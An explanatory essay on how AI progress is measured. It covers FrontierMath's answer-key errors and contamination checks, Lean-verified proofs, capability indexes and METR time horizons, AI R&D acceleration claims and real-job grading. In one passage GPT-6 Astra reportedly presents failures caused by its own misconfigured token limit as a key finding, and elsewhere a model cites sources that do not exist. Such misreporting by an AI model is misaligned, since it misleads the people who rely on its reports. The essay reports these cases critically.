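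A later test gave more direct evidence about whether OpenAI had trained on the solutions. OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch had held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, it should have scored higher on the 28. However, the held-back problems may have been easier or contained fewer errors. Epoch could check this by comparing other companies' models on the same two groups. GPT-5.2 Pro also came a year after the o3 announcement, so its results can't rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems.

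### How 1 in 20 became 42%

Besiroglu and colleagues had asked experts to review a random sample of the problems a second time, and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

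The second version of the benchmark appeared on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these figures:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch thus changed or dropped 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. An unlucky sample is very unlikely to explain the early estimate, because if 42% of problems are faulty, even a sample of 20 would contain fewer than two faulty ones only about once in 3,500 tries. Unless the problems added later were much worse, the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors.

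This is understandable, because a problem that takes days to solve also takes days to check independently. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead can easily make the same mistake. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx mentions lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. The post also reports that GPT-5.5 found many of the errors, but it gives no source for either statement.

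The errors had made the models look weaker than they were. In October 2025 Epoch found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. After allowing for a 10% error rate, it concluded that models probably couldn't solve about 20%. But if 42% had errors that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, only 58% were solvable as graded, and models had already solved nearly all of those. Most of the problems that seemed too hard may have had wrong answers recorded for them.

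Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised every model's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the new rankings as similar to the old ones and put Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied collected scores for two systems on the original and corrected versions of Tier 4. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to 75.6%.

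GPT-5.5's percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 48 before the corrections and 29 out of 40 after. It gained 12 problems, the same number that Epoch had corrected in Tier 4. The corrections explain the whole gain only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 and had received no credit for any of them before. More likely, it solved most of them, and chance or different settings in the new run explain the rest of the gain.

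The Google system stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead shrank from about 13 points to 3. The comparison is less exact because the Google system's first run had no limit on computing. Still, errors can affect some models more than others even when the ranking stays similar, and anyone who relied on the 13-point gap would have greatly overestimated the difference.

### What 40 out of 41 establishes

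OpenAI ran the Tier 4 test on GPT-6 Astra itself and reported a score of 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Two of the 43 problems are public and scores are normally based on the other 41, so these figures correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI's launch post has listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, 78% and 83% at different times, which correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

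Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 could be luck. If Fable also failed the one problem that Astra failed, there were four problems that only one of the models solved, and Astra solved all four. With two equally good models, one of them would solve all four such problems one time in eight. If Fable solved the problem that Astra failed, the split was five to one, which is even weaker evidence. Epoch had the same difficulty when scores were low. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Epoch called the difference statistically insignificant.

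The score is much better evidence of what Astra can do than of how far ahead of other models it is. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work for a score this close to 100%, because the range would extend above 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from about 87% to 99.9%. Even 87% would be remarkable on problems this hard, less than two years after the best models solved under 2% of a set that was easier on average.

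A nearly full score also suggests that few errors remain in Tier 4. The answers are too complicated to guess, so when a model and the answer key agree, both are probably right. A high score on SWE-bench Verified was not similar evidence that its tests were correct, because some of them required details that a model could know only from memory. The reasoning for Tier 4 holds only if Astra worked out the answers itself, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Separate scores for the problems that OpenAI can and can't see, like those Epoch published for GPT-5.2 Pro, would test whether it did.

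Strong results on FrontierMath don't guarantee reliability on easier work. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model, then close to the Tier 4 record, got a grade-school word problem wrong and cited mathematical sources that didn't exist or didn't contain the stated results. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but FrontierMath scores don't measure this, because the benchmark has no easy problems and doesn't grade citations.

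The order of models in mathematics also does not carry over to other fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* placed Astra first on an index of mathematics benchmarks but behind Fable 5.1 on a software engineering index, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Every problem in Tiers 1 to 4 already had a known answer. In January 2026 Epoch started a separate collection of problems that professional mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. These problems have no known answers to leak, although an unnoticed paper may occasionally contain one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems by how much a solution would matter. At the lowest level, "moderately interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. At the highest, "breakthrough", a typical mathematician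 would want to know about the solution even if it lay outside their own field.

These problems ask for constructions, meaning objects with specified properties, so a program can check a proposed solution even if no solution is known in advance. If models solved them all, Epoch AI would conclude that AI had reached or passed the frontier of research mathematics for a certain type of question, but not that it was superhuman at every part of research, since AI may be particularly well suited to finding constructions.

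Many famous problems require a proof instead, and checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose takes experts a lot of work. Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes most of that work, because anyone can run a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)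 reports further computer checks from outside Anthropic that confirmed it. Anthropic's commercial interest in the result has no bearing on whether the proof is correct. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's 25% FrontierMath score for o3 in the same way.

Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone has typed in. Suppose a conjecture is about all positive whole numbers, but the Lean version accidentally includes zero, where it fails. A model could "disprove" the conjecture in a line or two, and Lean would accept the result. So people still need to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. A misstated conjecture is the same kind of error as a wrong entry in FrontierMath's answer key, but it is much easier to find when the statement is public.

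A correct proof also doesn't show who did what. For the Riemann hypothesis, that information comes from Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the result shows what an expert and a model achieved together. The Lean code doesn't record the computing cost or the other problems that the company tried and failed to solve. If a laboratory attempts 200 open problems and solves two, it can announce both successes without disclosing its 1% success rate.

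Epoch's newest test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), measures that rate on 68 conjectures from a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

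The statements may still contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that Google's Formal Conjectures project had translated 50 of them into Lean, and Epoch had an AI translate the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed Epoch's first review, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts.

Astra's 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems are compatible because mathematicians had solved every Tier 4 problem before a model saw it, while nobody had solved the problems in the Erdős set. That set also excludes the problems AI had already solved by August. As with trick questions chosen because older models failed them, this selection affects the score, making AI look worse at open problems than it has been overall. The $300 budget also matters, since a company pursuing a famous result can spend far more. The 3% therefore measures what Astra can do alone, on a small budget,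 on the hard problems that remain.

Epoch found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors' greater willingness to disclose AI use. But the preprints cover whatever their authors were working on, so they show AI's usefulness across more of mathematics than a few famous theorems can.

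### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against using open problems as benchmarks. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, wrote that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that the matter was considered too urgent for a wider consultation. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before the declaration.

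The medallists agreed that AI can now solve major open problems. They objected that the companies' push to solve them is "detrimental to the science of mathematics", because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to Cornelißen's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), they reasoned that famous problems served as milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

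This is Goodhart's law applied to theorems. A solution used to be a good sign of new ideas that other mathematicians could learn and reuse. Once companies pursue solutions to demonstrate their models, they may get proofs that nobody learns anything from. A checked proof of a famous problem is still just as good evidence that AI can solve it, but may no longer show that AI has produced the kind of insight a human solution would have brought. Mathematicians can find that out only by studying the proof.

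Tao has also warned that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". In a passage that Willison quotes, he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. The supply of open problems for testing is also limited, because later models can train on published solutions. Epoch points out that a solved problem usually leads to a harder variant, so the supply may last, but scores on the new problems won't be comparable with those on the old ones.

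More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, though some prominent mathematicians disagreed with it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians could work through AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for one of the companies the declaration criticises, but the precedents are real. They support his view only if people do this slow work, and a company that wants to demonstrate its model has little reason to wait.

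*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with Gowers's attempt, at about the age of 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with a case that he didn't know Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, and he learned a lot although he failed. A student can evidently still learn from a solved problem, but it is less useful to a researcher whose career depends on solving it first.

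## Combining benchmarks into one curve of progress

The best score on FrontierMath went from almost nothing to almost 100% in less than two years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years. A single test therefore shows progress only while the leading models score in its middle range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the scale. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so it couldn't show that o3 was better.

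To find out whether AI is improving faster than it did in 2023, researchers have to combine many tests. Epoch AI infers each test's difficulty from models' scores on it. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to complete it, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis averages scores from a chosen set of tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a method from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

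score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. For example, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the programming test WeirdML have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it covers a narrower range.

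Models that took both an old and a new test link the ones that took only one of them. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1 and three models have these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X, from 2023 | 50% | – |
| Y, from 2024 | 88% | 12% |
| Z, from 2026 | – | 50% |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α. Model X's capability equals the old test's difficulty, and Z's equals the new test's. Y is 20 points above the old test's difficulty and 20 points below the new test's, so Z is 40 points ahead of X, although they never took the same test. Neither test alone could have measured that distance, because X would score about 2% on the new test and Z about 98% on the old one.

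In practice Epoch AI doesn't know the slopes either, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses no data on release dates or computing power, so the steady rise they found was not built into it. Epoch then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

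Errors can also enter through the links. If model Y had seen some of the old test's answers in training and scored 95% instead of 88%, it would appear 29 points above X, and Z would appear 49 points above X instead of 40. The three models would stay in the same order, but progress would look almost a quarter faster.

With real data too, a stable ranking of models is weak evidence that a measured rate of progress is reliable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a related method to estimate how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality, and its main estimate was 0.73 log points a year. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998, but changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year.

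### How much a few points mean

Soon after GPT-6 Astra's launch, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On 23 October, Epoch AI scored them 169 and 166. Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Comparing Astra's first score with Fable 5.1's later one would show a tie, although Astra was ahead both times.

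In November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch moved scores by about a point on average. Epoch put the probability that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, and the probability that it was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. Astra and Opus 5.5 had both scored 169 in October.

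If the errors are normally distributed and Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was still three points, a 99% probability that Astra is better implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. A one-point lead would then leave about a 22% chance that the two models are ranked in the wrong order.

These probabilities assume that the formula is right, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to the influence of one detail. The calculation can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch treats it as 99.9%. That choice could matter because, on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, but 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the problem grows as leading models reach 100% on more tests.

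### METR's time horizon

METR also fits an S-shaped curve, but it measures difficulty in human working time. It establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the tasks, and finds the curve that best fits the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β is the steepness. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, the example is Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may finish such tasks much faster.

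A horizon of nearly five hours also doesn't mean a model can be trusted with five hours of work. If β were 0.8, Opus 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 51 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about one minute. If β were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 91 minutes. The 50% horizon is the same in both cases, so we can't infer much about reliability from it.

Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a unit that people understand. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). Some of that agreement is automatic, since any two measures that rise over the years will correlate.

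The estimated speed depends on which models researchers include. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. On the revised tasks of January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 on, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

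A time horizon can rise without limit in principle, but to measure it METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and longer tasks take more expert time to prepare. By May 2026 its tasks were already unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

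### The Artificial Analysis index and what one number hides

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. The firm multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds the results. This is easier to follow than the ECI, but replacing a test changes the scale. In this invented example, the first version of an index averages tests A and B, and the second replaces A, which is nearly saturated, with the harder test C:

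| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 90% | 30% | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Newer | 94% | 50% | 40% | 72 | 45 |

The newer model leads by 12 points in version 1 and by 25 in version 2, although neither model has changed. Someone who compared the older model's 60 with the newer model's 45 would conclude that AI had got worse. To show a fair trend, the firm has to run old models on the new tests, which it can do only while those models remain available.

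Such changes are hard to avoid because an index of saturated tests can't separate the best models. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

Astra's launch showed how far two indexes can disagree. The table combines Lee's figures with those in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

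| Model | ECI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 61 |

Astra led on the ECI, but on the other index it was five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with its predecessor. The indexes use different tests and combine them differently, so both can be accurate.

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some fields. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, meaning it did as well on the mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis found the same order in its index for coding agents, with 70 for Fable 5.1 and 67 for Astra. Astra has the higher general ECI, so someone using that score to choose between the two for programming would have picked the one that did worse on programming tests.

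Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern between companies. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, while Gemini models did better on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Even a high score in every field wouldn't guarantee useful work, since the two models at the top of the ECI in November failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

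### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

In autumn 2026 the argument moved from whether AI was stagnating to whether it was accelerating, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The most detailed evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that they concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

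The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes it as covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the two groups, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

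| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval excludes a constant rate, but it covers only one way of analysing the data. The lowest estimate from the alternative analyses, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies' models.

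Critics asked whether the data showed a faster rate or a single jump. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. On LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew the graph with different lines and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

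These accounts lead to different predictions for the next year. The graph's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the rate has doubled, next year's gain should be about 29 points. If most of the recent gain came from one jump, next year's should be about 15, and under dprkay's version about 25. A doubled rate and dprkay's version would be hard to tell apart within a year, but a return to 15 would soon show that METR's conclusion was wrong.

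The cause is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by another LessWrong user, proposed a simpler explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had one speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving later. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025.

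If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's rate should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good coding agents should speed up too. The factor of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with either explanation, because Anthropic's own models contribute to it.

METR may have had better evidence on these questions than it published, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled these questions.

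Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Later public models offer an independent check. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the ECI, five points above Astra's record from about ten weeks earlier. At the established rate of 14 points a year, the expected rise over that period was two to three points. Epoch noted that the score was above the trend but "just one data point".

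### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining loss rather than benchmarks. During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If p is always 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

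In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), working for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss would fall more in nine months of 2026 than it had in the previous three years.

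This is surprising, because under standard scaling laws each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before. If the figures are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. That doesn't mean models are becoming useful seven times faster, because perplexity doesn't measure how much a given fall adds to a model's abilities.

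*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, gave an ordinary explanation for the break. It suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw didn't claim that this explanation was certainly true, but considered it the default that any alternative would have to improve on.

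If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up the backlog. If the fall continues at the same rate through several more generations of models, that explanation becomes much less likely. The sample could also explain the break, because OpenAI's code may resemble the newest models' training data more than the older models' data, which would make it easier for the newest models to predict. In that case, other kinds of text would show a smaller break or none.

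There is already some evidence that the break overstates the change in overall capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

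The ECI and METR's capability index, the MCI, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Two models with the same loss can therefore get very different results if one uses those tokens better. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

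### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

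*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He made the remark in an interview published on 29 November. It doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If new improvements are getting harder to find, AI assistance could be keeping the rate steady. The company had also released more models in the meantime.

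Further models as far above the trend as Argon would undermine the claim of a steady rise. More computing power can explain one exception, but repeated exceptions would be a new trend. Outsiders would also need to know whether the internal index can still register a faster rise, because if its tests are close to saturation, a real acceleration could look like a straight line.

### Could the choice of tests make the curve steeper?

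A combined curve can steepen even if no ability is improving faster. Suppose models gain 20 points a year on programming tests and 5 on writing tests. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If its makers gradually increase the share of programming tests to 80%, the index ends up rising by 17 points a year, or 1.36 times as fast. Even an index of only programming tests would rise just 1.6 times as fast as the original, so a change in the mix of tests could explain a moderate acceleration more easily than a doubling.

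Real indexes are open to this problem because developers and testers favour the same kinds of task. Epoch AI looks for diverse benchmarks that are also economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Companies have the most reason to train for valuable and popular tests. Developers' selective reporting of scores is another source of bias, which Epoch reduces by running its own tests and publishing the results whatever they are.

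Epoch AI checked four measures for the earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It found none on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The acceleration on other measures could therefore be real but limited to the kinds of work that companies train models to do.

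The same check would help test the 2026 claims. If Anthropic's models had shown an equal speedup in progress on tests that the company neither wrote nor trained for, the choice of tests would be unlikely to explain the speedup. The AECI can't show this, because most of its benchmarks are internal and, as METR noted, they are increasingly saturated.

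## Grading models on real jobs

An index can only combine existing tests, and most of those have answers that software can check. Some researchers instead give models tasks from actual jobs and have people judge the results as they would a colleague's or contractor's work. Like a vibe check, this method relies on realistic work and human judgement, but every model gets the same tasks and must meet the same requirements.

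In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he recommends repeating such trials to see how fast AI improves. In October Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks based on its staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. People graded the work against a rubric, a written list of requirements an employee would have to meet.

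In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

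Epoch's capabilities index would not have predicted these results. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they tied on the work tasks. In November, their successors roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on those tasks.

With so few tasks, even a 17-point gap could be luck, depending on how much the gap varies from task to task. If the November test also had 11 tasks and the gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across them, the 95% confidence interval for Fable's lead would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it would run from about −3 to 37, which includes zero.

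### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October test if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

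A report like this can meet most of a rubric's requirements, with working code and readable charts, and still mislead anyone who relies on it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work. Someone still has to find the report's mistakes, which may mean checking the whole experiment, and the models tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

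Meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them, because small chances of failure add up. The same happens over the steps of a coding job. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a larger test showed a similar gap. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that take several weeks and involve thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

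Counting only perfect work can also mislead, because a draft that misses one requirement may take five minutes to fix. Neither measure shows how long a person would need to make the work acceptable, which is what employers most need to know when deciding whether to use a model.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but the results then understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with a full score, an average of 65% would have become 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work, so the number of removed tasks is also a measure of progress.

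The standard also reflects one employer's taste. For a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but made a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Another employer might have wanted the extra detail. Graders who know which model made a chart may grade it more generously if they expect that model to do well. Hiding the models' names would help prevent this. Mixing in employees' first drafts, as METR did with human code repairs, would help show how strict the standard is.

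### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has many more tasks and a wider range of employers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include animations, product designs, architectural drawings, music and games. Each has the original brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's delivered work. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. The makers keep 230 of the projects private and use those for scoring.

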